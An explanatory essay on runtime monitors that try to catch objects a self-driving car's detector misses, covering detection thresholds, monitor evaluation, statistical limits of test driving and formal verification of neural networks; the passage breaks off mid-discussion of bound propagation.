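# Can runtime monitors catch every object that a self-driving car fails to detect?

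## Missed objects and the monitors meant to catch them

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver, at least on certain roads and in certain weather. Its software usually works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) collect data, a perception stage turns the data into a description of the surroundings, and a control stage uses it to plan and follow a path. According to *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023), the description is commonly an object list, which gives the position and size of each nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist.

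The object detector, today a neural network trained on recorded scenes in which people have marked the objects, produces the list. Sometimes it leaves out an object, such as a pedestrian standing on the road. Engineers call this a miss, or a false negative. Nobody has proved that a detector finds every object that matters in all weather, light and places, so many engineers add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the detector during driving and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an error. Whether such a monitor can catch every miss depends a good deal on what "every miss" means.

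### From sensor data to an object list

For each frame (one camera image or one lidar sweep) the network proposes many candidate boxes. Each box has a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Several candidates usually pile up on the same object, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the best of them and drops the rest. Then comes the score threshold. In the notation of Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, if 𝒟 is the set of remaining boxes and p(R) is the score of box R, the detector's list at threshold c is

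D(c) = { R ∈ 𝒟 : p(R) > c }.

The detector discards every detection that scores at or below the threshold c. Lowering the threshold keeps more real objects but also more phantoms, which are detections of objects that aren't there. In *Safe Perception*, Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) measured this for PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, on recorded drives with 3,046 objects close to the car. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 90 objects and reported 9 phantoms. At 0.2, it missed 20 and reported 115. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 recovered only two more objects and raised the number of phantoms to 224. A threshold of 0.8 removed every phantom, but the detector missed 542 real objects.

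So one cannot simply lower the threshold until the misses stop. Of the 44 pedestrian detectors that Feifel and colleagues trained, seven still missed a clearly visible pedestrian within braking distance at a threshold of 0.01, which lets through almost any detection. The worst miss rate was 0.29%, or one pedestrian out of 348. The right threshold also changes with the conditions. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tested a camera detector with general-purpose training and a limit of 20% missed objects. With a threshold set on clear days, it missed 28 to 36% at night. Getting back within the limit meant accepting between 43 and 117 phantoms per image, and a planner probably could not use such a list.

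Whether an object counts as missed also depends on how closely a detector's box must match it. A common measure of this match is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the box and the object's true outline share, divided by the total area that they cover. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) requires an IoU of at least 0.5 and defines the miss rate as misses divided by all real objects. Buerkle and colleagues accept any overlap. A lorry whose box has an IoU of one third is therefore missed under the first rule but detected under the second. Miss counts from different papers should be compared only after checking which rule each paper uses.

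### Why a miss is silent

An object that the detector misses leaves no evidence in its object list, whereas a dead camera leaves a frozen or black image. The list for an empty road is identical to the list for a road with one undetected pedestrian. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) points out that the planner gets no indication that anything is absent. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) uses the term "silent failures" for cases in which a detector confidently returns an empty result although objects are present.

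Confidence scores can sometimes reveal a missed object, if the detector produced a candidate box for it that scored just under the threshold. But a missed object may leave no candidate box at all, and then there is no low score to find. A high score, meanwhile, doesn't prove that the input resembles anything in the training data. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned some digit a probability above 0.95. That was an image classifier on a toy problem, but the same limitation applies to object detectors.

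The deeper problem is the lack of ground truth, meaning the correct answers to check the detector against. In the laboratory, people label the recordings and a script counts the misses, but nobody labels what a car's sensors record as it drives. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with ordinary runtime checks on software, where the checking program can read the state of the system and compare it with a rule. A check on a boiler, for example, can read the pressure. A perception monitor would have to check whether an object is there, which is what the detector was supposed to determine. Every method for catching misses on the road is therefore indirect.

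Not every miss is dangerous, because most systems include a tracker, which remembers objects from earlier frames and bridges short gaps. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, a rate that Cheng and colleagues describe as realistic, those fourteen frames take 1.4 seconds, and any later alarm would come too late to prevent the crash.

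### How to grade a monitor

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 frames, the detector misses one object in each of 100 frames and makes no errors in the other 900.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a miss | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Frames without a miss | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The monitor's recall is the share of misses it catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Its false-alarm rate is the share of error-free frames in which it raises an alarm, here 90 of 900, or 10%. At ten frames a second the whole test lasts 100 seconds, so even a 10% rate would give this car nearly one false alarm every second.

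The monitor's recall is easy to confuse with the detector's. If the 1,000 frames contain 5,000 objects and the detector found 4,900, the detector's recall is 98%. The monitor's 80% recall applies only to the 100 objects the detector missed. Both systems therefore miss 20 objects, or 0.4% of the total.

Most monitors give each frame a score, and engineers choose afterwards how high a score must be to raise an alarm. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how good the scores are, independently of that choice. It is the chance that a random frame with an error scores higher than a random frame without one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect scoring gives 1. Suppose three frames with a missed object score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four frames without one score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The frame with the missed object scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs,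 so the AUROC is 9/12 = 0.75.

Catching all three misses means lowering the cutoff to 0.3, where two of the four good frames also set off the alarm, a false-alarm rate of 50%. A monitor can have a decent AUROC despite this problem, so for a safety function the false-alarm rate at the recall the function needs is more useful.

The example counts frames, as much of the research does. Some earlier monitors predicted a frame's mean average precision, a score averaged over object classes, but *LFA* (2026) argues that such averages can mask a single missed object. *LFA* labels a frame an error if the detector missed anything in it. Yatbaz and colleagues use a similar label in TRIM, restricted to road users in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. In 918 of their 6,019 test frames, about 15%, the lidar detector CenterPoint missed at least one of these road users or placed it more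 than 3 m off. A frame-level alarm doesn't show where the missing object is.

### Which objects matter

A parked car 300 m away on a side street can go missing without consequences. A safety-relevant object is one that the vehicle could hit, given its own motion and the reasonable worst-case motion of others. For a stationary obstacle straight ahead, the stopping distance sets the limit:

d = v t + v²/(2a)

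Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs about 23 m to stop and a car at 100 km/h about 78 m, because the second term grows with the square of the speed. The distance also depends heavily on grip. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs about 142 m to stop from 100 km/h. Feifel and colleagues used a similar formula with a low friction value and added margins, and got 22 m for a car at only 30 km/h.

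Moving objects complicate this, because an oncoming car also closes the gap and a cyclist can swerve in from the side. Mori and colleagues assume that, during the car's reaction time and after it, the other road user may do the most dangerous thing that physics and traffic rules permit, while the car can count only on a guaranteed minimum of braking. They treat an object as irrelevant if it takes away none of the car's safe options even in this worst case. Their work covers only motorways, and they consider relevance insufficiently defined in the field as a whole.

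Buerkle and colleagues use a simpler zone that extends 36 m ahead and 8.5 m to each side. They keep only the parts that are road and require the system to find at least the closest object in each lane. With the delay and braking assumed above, a car travelling at about 65 km/h can stop within 36 m, so the zone is too short for motorway speeds.

Standard test sets often use rules of thumb to decide which objects a detector is tested on. Mori and colleagues mention one that evaluates only objects above a certain height in the image, and another with a fixed distance limit for each class. The usual benchmark for pedestrian detectors selects pedestrians by visibility and height in pixels, and Feifel and colleagues show a scene in which it leaves out a person standing directly in front of the car. A detector can therefore score well on such a benchmark without being tested on that person.

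### Three kinds of unseen condition

An unseen condition is one that is absent from the data used to develop the system. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, trace the problem to a closed-world assumption in training, that every input belongs to a known set of categories. They name two ways the real world can differ from the data. It may contain a new object, such as an overturned trailer or a kind of scooter that went on sale last month, or a new environment, such as a dust storm or a city whose streets look different, where the cars and people are ordinary.

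New combinations of familiar elements should be considered separately. A training set may hold thousands of pedestrians by day and thousands of empty streets by night, but very few pedestrians by night. Collecting more data helps less than one would hope, because thirty elements, such as ten types of object, ten kinds of weather and light, and ten kinds of road, can form a thousand combinations.

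Researchers often discuss out-of-distribution (OOD) input instead, meaning sensor data unlike the training data by some chosen measure. Cheng and colleagues note that the field defines the concept ambiguously. Detecting unfamiliar input is also different from detecting missed objects, though related, and the misses are what matter for safety. A detector may handle a strange-looking street well, and it may miss a half-hidden pedestrian on a street much like those in its training set. Zimmermann and colleagues base their work on this distinction. They train a monitor to predict when a detector will miss people, and want it to ignore harmless novelty.

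Unseen conditions can lie well inside the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, light and speeds a system is designed for. Developers often define the ODD only implicitly, by the data they happened to collect, as Cheng and colleagues concede. Conditions missing from the data are then missing from the definition too.

### Two families of monitor

A second-source monitor compares the object list with other data or with the result of another method. Signs of a miss include lidar points that rise from the road where the list shows free space, a van that was listed for ten frames and is missing from the eleventh, and a cyclist detected in the left image of a stereo camera but not in the right. The monitor only needs to determine that something is there, not what it is; the one that Buerkle and colleagues built works mainly from lidar geometry. But if both sources overlook the same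 object, the monitor has no conflict to detect. A survey by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, lists this as a drawback of all such methods, because they presuppose that enough of the sources are right.

An introspection monitor works from the detector's own outputs or internal signals, usually activations, which are the numbers passed from one layer of the network to the next. In a typical design, engineers run the finished detector over labelled recordings, note the frames in which it missed something, and train a second, smaller network to tell those frames from the rest. On the road there are no labels, so the second network uses only the activations. TRIM follows this design and adds a short memory of recent frames. The car needs no extra sensor, but the monitor learns the patterns that accompany misses in the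 recordings, and misses in new conditions may not produce the same patterns.

Some designs fall between the two families. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, which makes DINO a kind of second source. The survey by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman uses "introspection" for both families, so a paper with that word in its title could be about either.

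The survey gives two examples of what a car can do after an alarm. A car that must manage without a human can perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, and a car with a driver on standby can hand over control. Both fallbacks carry risks. Needless braking in fast traffic is a hazard, for example, which is one more reason false alarms matter.

### The claim in parts

In 2022, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel Labs argued that perception should detect all safety-relevant objects, but that with limited data it is hardly possible to prove that it will work without faults, because the car may meet unknown objects or conditions. They proposed adding a monitor, and required that the detector and monitor together miss no safety-relevant object. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

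A claim that a monitor catches every missed object is meaningful only if it includes a limit on the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that sounds an alarm in every frame has 100% recall but leaves the car unable to drive. The claim must also specify which objects the sensors could register in the first place. Buerkle and colleagues assume that the relevant objects are visible and leave hidden ones to other methods, so the objects they consider do not include a child behind a parked van.

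Limiting the task to "safety-relevant" objects makes it feasible, but it also lets researchers dismiss the remaining misses as irrelevant after the test. Buerkle and colleagues discount the few objects that their monitor still missed, on the ground that a nearer vehicle stood in between. They properly based this on a definition they had set out beforehand, but readers of such results need to check each time that the definition came before the test.

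Researchers cannot test on truly unseen conditions, because a condition is no longer unseen once somebody has recorded it. They can only approximate such conditions by leaving out all night scenes, all bicycles or a whole city while building the system, then testing on what they left out. Many tests do not do even this. In the Intel study, the validation frames came from the same drives as the training frames, so the study provides evidence about misses in familiar surroundings but almost none about misses in new ones.

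The last distinction is between "proved" and "measured". A measured recall describes one detector, one monitor and one set of recordings, while a proof covers every case that its premises allow. For instance, one could prove that a monitor which never discards lidar points well above the road surface will flag every object that returns such points. But no proof about the software can show whether every pedestrian in heavy rain returns them.

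## What test driving and test data can show statistically

To show that misses are rare, a developer can drive the car or replay recordings and count the labeled objects that are missing from the detector's object list. But a detector with no misses in a test may still have a miss rate well above zero, especially if the test is small.

### A test without failures

Suppose the detector misses each object with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all n objects in a test is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

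(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a detector finds all n objects in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. A detector that found all 348 pedestrians in the test by Feifel and colleagues could therefore still be missing one pedestrian in 116. Finding all of 3,000 objects lowers the limit to one in 1,000, and a limit of one in a million takes 3 million objects. If the detector misses one object, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so engineers who want to allow for one miss and still show a limit of one in 1,000 need 4,700 objects. They must set that number before the test, because extending the test after a miss gives a bad detector a second chance to pass by luck.

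Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that a test with 95% confidence only limits how often a system that is worse than required will pass. It doesn't give the probability that a system which passed meets the requirement.

The same arithmetic applies to monitors, but test cases are scarcer because only objects the detector missed count. To show that a monitor overlooks at most one miss in 100, engineers must test it on about 300 independent misses, and it must catch all of them. If the detector misses one object in 1,000, engineers need about 300,000 labelled objects to find that many misses, and they need more if the detector is better.

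### Miles and deaths

In the best-known use of the bound for whole vehicles, *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates how far self-driving cars must travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven, so the rule of three gives 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

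A test of 275 million miles is the most favourable case, since it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths over that distance on average, so they would pass only 5% of the time, as the test is designed to ensure. But cars twice as safe would still cause 1.5 deaths on average and pass only about 22% of the time.

The larger figures in the report allow for deaths during test driving. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires observing about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

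Showing that the cars are better than human drivers is harder still. Suppose their true death rate, λ₁, is 20% below the human rate, λ₀. The distance needed is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁))²

In this calculation, 1.645 sets the confidence at 95% and 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so if the fleet really is 20% better, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. The fleet would have to drive 11.3 billion miles, during which about 99 people would die. Leaving out 0.842 reduces the distance to 5 billion miles, but the test then has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. With both values, detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

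| Miles needed to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic because the calculations assume that the human death rate is known and fixed. The rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and had since fallen.

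The table also shows that test driving works for measuring crashes, which are common enough to count. On the same schedule, a fleet of 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in about 46 days. But putting that many cars on public roads amounts to releasing them, and the test was supposed to come before release. Robotaxi crash records also accumulate after release. They measure the performance of the whole car and are little help in estimating how often its detector missed something without consequences.

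### The argument from life-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that no practical amount of testing can show that aircraft controls and similar systems fail as rarely as they must. Some of their premises apply to detectors better than others do.

Engineers require that such a system fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli treat failure as random because nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will arrive, even though software doesn't wear out and the same input in the same state always produces the same result. If each input has the same probability p of triggering a fault, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for the detector.

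They calculate the test time from these premises. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours means one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours on average. If one copy of the system is tested, the first failure is expected after 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies, it is expected after 114 years, but one failure is still a poor basis for an estimate.

Developers can also test a program until it fails, repair it, test it again, and extrapolate the improvement with a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program from an earlier experiment, in which removing the first six bugs had reduced the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. At ten inputs a second, the required failure probability per input is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.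 For the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Running tests faster than real time helps only when inputs are rare. A system that takes one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to process it could complete the required test in 16 days. But a flight controller and a typical car detector each take ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli add that somebody must also decide whether each output was right, which often takes longer than producing it. For a detector, a person usually does this by drawing boxes on images.

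Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a parallel argument in the same year about what an engineer can reasonably believe after a system runs without failing. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the outset, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. To be confident that it will run for a billion hours without failing, an engineer needs at least a billion failure-free hours of evidence.

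A later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000), showed how quickly the gains from fixing faults shrink. In one command-and-control system, reaching a mean time to failure of 289 seconds took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 seconds took 70 times that long. Developers tend to find and fix the frequent faults early, which leaves a large stock of rare ones. In nine IBM products, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of operation.

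How much of this applies to cars depends mostly on the required failure rate. Matching human drivers at 25 miles an hour means about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is thousands of times less strict than the requirement in the aviation example. Kalra and Paddock therefore estimate that a small fleet would need years or centuries of test driving, not a million years. The objection to growth models is probably stronger for a detector, because a neural network has no list of separate bugs to remove, and retraining it to fix one kind of miss can change its output for any input.

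### Frames, updates and combinations

The rule of three requires independent trials, and consecutive frames are far from independent. If a pedestrian is in view for six seconds, a camera running at ten frames a second records that person 60 times, in the same clothes and light and against much the same background. A test with no misses in 3,000 independent images would limit the miss rate to 0.1%. If the 3,000 images show only 50 different pedestrians, the limit could be as high as 3/50, or 6%.

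Most cases fall between these extremes. A rough correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per pedestrian and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. With m = 60 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 images provide as much evidence as about 98 independent ones, and the limit is about 3%. Pedestrians on the same street in the same rain are also related, so treating each pedestrian as independent can still overstate the evidence. Berk and colleagues (2017) extended the calculation of how much testing is needed to dependent errors, including errors shared between sensors. They found that testing a multi-sensor system can be feasible if the dependence is weak, though they simplified the way sensors are combined to a majority vote.

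Software updates also limit what past test driving can show. Littlewood points out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that the history before the repair contains no information about it. To be conservative, he treats the repaired program as new and counts only the failure-free running since the repair. Under this rule, a company that updates its detector every month would never collect more than a month of evidence.

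Engineers can avoid some new test driving by running a new version of a detector on old recordings. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) calls this open-loop testing. It doesn't work for the car as a whole, because the recording doesn't change when the car brakes. And once engineers have studied the misses in a recording and retrained the detector to fix them, a clean result on that recording no longer counts as an independent test. They need fresh data, or a set of recordings that they never look at during development.

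Because an overall miss rate is an average, it can hide a total failure in a rare combination of conditions. If one encounter in 2,000 involves a person in a wheelchair at night, and the detector misses every one of them, its overall miss rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points. Engineers would therefore like a separate bound on the miss rate for each combination.

Ten factors with four levels each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The factors could be object type, distance, visibility, clothing, light, rain, road surface, background, speed and dirt on the lens. Bounding the miss rate at one in 1,000 for each combination takes about 3,000 labelled objects with no misses, or about 3.1 billion objects across all combinations.

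Even this many objects is too few for a claim about all combinations at once. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so if the true miss rate were one in 1,000 for every combination, about 5% of them, some 52,000, would pass by luck. Keeping the chance of even one false pass at 5% takes nearly 17,000 objects per combination, or almost 18 billion in total.

Engineers routinely assume that many of the combinations are impossible or hardly matter, and that a detector which works at 20 m and at 40 m probably works at 30 m. These assumptions about the world and the detector are reasonable, but the test data don't establish them. The list of factors is also never complete. Hoss and colleagues report that the literature considers it impossible to specify a perception system in full, except by pointing to its training set, and considers its testing incomplete in general.

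### The chance of meeting something new

If nobody can list every condition, one can at least estimate how often a car will meet one that the data lack. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. Sort the encounters in a data set into types and count the types that occur exactly once. In the notation of *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), if Φ₁ is that count and n the number of encounters, the estimated chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type is

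M₀ ≈ Φ₁/n

If one of the n encounters in the data is removed at random, the probability that its type no longer appears among the rest is Φ₁/n, where Φ₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once. The removed encounter represents the next one on the road, so Φ₁/n estimates the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type.

Suppose a company has sorted 10,000 encounters into types, and 60 types occur only once. The estimated chance that the next encounter is a new type is 60/10,000 = 0.6%. An extension of this estimate by Good and Toulmin predicts how many new types further driving will reveal. If 25 types occur twice and 12 occur three times, another 5,000 encounters should add about 0.5 × 60 − 0.25 × 25 + 0.125 × 12 ≈ 25 types. The predictions become unstable when the new driving would more than double the data.

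*NOVA* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery with AI, notes that the standard guarantees for this estimate assume independent draws and allow an error on the order of 1/√n. With 10,000 encounters, that is about one percentage point, which is larger than the 0.6% in the example. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports an earlier proof that, for some distributions of the rare types, the relative error does not shrink to zero even with unlimited data.

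Researchers in language modelling have used Good-Turing for decades to account for word sequences missing from their training text. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses it to estimate how often a deployed model will operate in conditions with too little data. The paper counts any condition with fewer than a chosen number of examples. This makes more sense for safety than counting only unseen conditions, because a single example of a pedestrian in fog supports no useful bound. However, the paper applies the method to sensing on small devices, not to driving.

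Driving researchers have used a related method based on the coupon collector's problem of how many packets one must buy to get every card in a series. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) adds an imaginary category with a small probability to the known ones, then draws scenarios at random until every category has turned up. The researchers can use the number of draws to state, with a chosen confidence, that a data set of a given size contains every category more frequent than the imaginary one.

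That guarantee can hold even if the unseen types are common when taken together. For example, 10,000 types of rare event that each make up one encounter in a million would together make up 1% of encounters. A data set of 100,000 encounters would probably contain every type more frequent than a few in 100,000, but it would contain fewer than a tenth of these rare types, and about 0.9% of future encounters would still involve a type missing from the data. The essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* predicts that self-driving cars will face this sort of distribution. The Good-Turing estimate would be close to 0.9% here, because about 900 of the rare types would appear exactly once in the data.

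These results depend on how types are defined. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out that with two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, a database reaches full coverage at once. With categories fine enough to separate every jacket colour, nearly every encounter is unique and the Good-Turing estimate approaches 100%, although the car may still detect objects of a new type. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) offers a more disciplined approach, in which engineers define the categories as a tree of features, calculate how many combinations the tree allows, and list those that the test drives never produced. The list helps engineers plan further drives, but it can include only features that somebody thought to put in the tree.

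### Attempts to shorten the test

Software testers have long handled large numbers of combinations by testing pairs of settings. Ten factors with four levels each give 720 pairs, and about thirty well-chosen combinations can include every pair at least once. This works well for faults that appear whenever two particular settings occur together. A detector's misses are partly random, so each pair needs 3,000 objects. Each object counts towards 45 pairs, so a perfectly balanced set of 48,000 objects would be enough, which is feasible.

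Pairwise testing needs fewer tests because it doesn't cover every larger combination. A person in dark clothing, half hidden by a parked car, in rain and at night, is a combination of four settings. Ten factors allow 53,760 combinations of four settings, and thirty tests cover at most 6,300 of them. Pairwise testing is good for finding weak spots, but a test with no misses limits the miss rate for each pair only on average over the other conditions tested with that pair.

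In principle, simulation can provide as many encounters as developers want. According to Peter Popov, a reliability researcher in London, developers looked for alternatives such as scenario-based testing because of the mileage needed. In scenario-based testing, engineers run the car through selected situations, often in simulation. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that this practice still lacks a statistical basis.

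The main problem with testing detectors in simulation is the sensor data. Hoss and colleagues explain that sensors interact with the real environment in ways that are hard to reproduce, so real-world tests "remain pivotal". A billion simulated pedestrians put a tight limit on the miss rate in the simulator. Applying that limit to the road also requires a limit on the difference between the simulated and real miss rates, which takes data on real pedestrians in the same conditions. If the difference must stay below one in 1,000, thousands of real pedestrians are again needed for each condition. Simulation is much better at finding failures than at limiting the real miss rate, because one simulated miss is enough to suggest a real test.

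Importance sampling makes real tests more efficient by including difficult conditions more often than they occur on the road, then weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose rainy nights account for 1% of encounters on the road, and engineers make them 50% of the test. The detector misses 50 objects in 5,000 encounters on rainy nights and 5 in 5,000 other encounters. The raw miss rate is 0.55%, but weighting each group by its real share gives 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.109%. The engineers also get far more data on rainy nights, since 10,000 encounters in ordinary driving would include only about 100 in those conditions.

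The correction requires knowing how often each condition occurs in real driving, which is hard when a route varies in dozens of ways at once. It also cannot account for conditions left out of the test. Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that combined importance sampling with road testing of driver-assistance systems, and they call the combination hypothetical for now.

Another proposal is to use what engineers already know. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each failure rate seems before the test, and updates it with the results. With a flat prior and no failures in n miles, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n, the same as before. A common alternative, Jeffreys' prior, gives 1.9/n and would cut the 275 million miles to about 176 million. This reduction comes from the prior rather than from test data, because Jeffreys'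 prior puts more weight on very low failure rates from the start.

Evidence from an earlier model of the same car would be a better reason for a favourable prior. If 200 million clean miles with the old software counted in full, the new software would need only 75 million more. But Betschinske and colleagues observe that small software changes can alter a car's behaviour considerably, and that there is no standard method for deciding how much weight to give old evidence. They recommend the flat prior until there is one.

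The most systematic recent study of the problem, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, assessed ten ways to reduce the test distance under ISO 21448. This international standard covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as a detector overlooking a pedestrian. The study's main example is an automatic emergency braking system that brakes for no reason, which is easier to notice during a drive than a missed object. The standard's example formula for the distance is −ln(α)/A, where A is the acceptable rate and α is the accepted chance that a system worse than required passes. With α = 0.05, the distance is about 3/A, which is the rule of three. The standard doesn't prescribe α, and its example uses a confidence of only 67%. Raising that to 99% makes the distance more than four times as long.

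One option is to split the hazard into parts. A missed object can cause a collision only if it is in the car's path, so the rate of these collisions is the rate of such encounters times the probability of a miss in each. Suppose the acceptable rate is one collision per 100 million miles, and a pedestrian steps into the car's path once every 1,000 miles. The detector may then miss at most one such pedestrian in 100,000, and showing this takes 300,000 encounters without a miss. On ordinary roads, that many encounters take 300 million miles, the same distance needed to test the collision rate directly.

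The split helps only if engineers can collect the encounters faster than by ordinary driving, for example from recordings made by older cars. They must then show that these encounters resemble the ones the new car will meet, a step that Betschinske and colleagues describe as unsolved. If only one miss in 50 leads to a collision, the permitted miss rate rises fiftyfold and the required test shrinks in proportion. But engineers have to establish that fraction, and it may change with the car's driving style.

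They conclude that, of the ten approaches, "none are free from missing links or other substantial shortcomings", and none can fully replace road testing. The draft technical specification ISO/TS 5083 seems to take a practical approach. For cars that let the driver look away under certain conditions, it suggests roughly as much road testing as for today's systems that require constant supervision. Betschinske and colleagues note that deriving the required test distance in the usual way would give a target no developer could meet.

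## What can be proved about detection, and under which assumptions

A test bounds the miss rate only in the conditions it samples, while a proof could also cover conditions that nobody has recorded. Engineers already prove properties of other parts of a self-driving car. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) mentions successes in obstacle avoidance, compliance with road rules and control. Proving properties of perception is harder, and the first difficulty is stating what to prove.

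### The missing definition

For a detector f, the statement would be something like this:

for every sensor reading x within the ODD, if x shows a pedestrian, then f(x) contains a box that matches the pedestrian.

Proving that a detector finds every pedestrian requires exact definitions of both the detector and the images that show a pedestrian. The detector is already defined exactly, as a fixed formula with known weights. But a two-megapixel colour image is a list of six million numbers, and nobody has written a formal rule for which lists show a pedestrian. If such a rule existed and a computer could evaluate it quickly, the car could use it as a perfect detector in place of the neural network. Labelled recordings provide only examples, and even people have to make judgement calls about a mannequin, a poster or a reflection in a shop window.

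ACAS Xu, by contrast, is a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has five inputs that describe the states of the aircraft, so a safety rule for the network is a statement about five numbers that, unlike single pixels, are each meaningful. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists ten such rules among the tasks in the annual contest for verification tools.

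A specification can avoid the problem by constraining only the detector's outputs. Antonante and colleagues quote a rule that if the detector reports a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it must still report the same object as a cyclist, with a probability above 0.6, in the next five frames. A monitor can check this without knowing what is on the road. But a detector that never reports the cyclist doesn't break the rule. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a formal specification is usually incomplete and may capture only some of the necessary safety aspects.

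Researchers can also use a second neural network to define the images. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a generator turns five numbers into a camera image of a vehicle ahead. One number sets the distance and the other four vary the surroundings. "An image of a vehicle at 20 m" is then defined as any image that the generator produces for that distance, and a tool can try to prove that another network estimates the distance correctly. However, the images are at most 64 by 64 pixels, and the proof covers only the vehicles and streets that the generator can draw. Researchers would again have to test whether those include the ones on a real road.

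### Proofs about one image

Neural-network verification usually avoids defining a pedestrian by starting from an image that a person has already labelled. Let x₀ be that image, ε the largest permitted change to any pixel value and c the score threshold. The tool tries to prove that

for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, the detector still reports the object with a score above c.

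There are far too many such images to test one by one, so the tool calculates a range for each neuron's output. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool uses the ranges from each layer to calculate those in the next. If the final range for the object's score lies wholly above c, no permitted change can make the detector miss the object.

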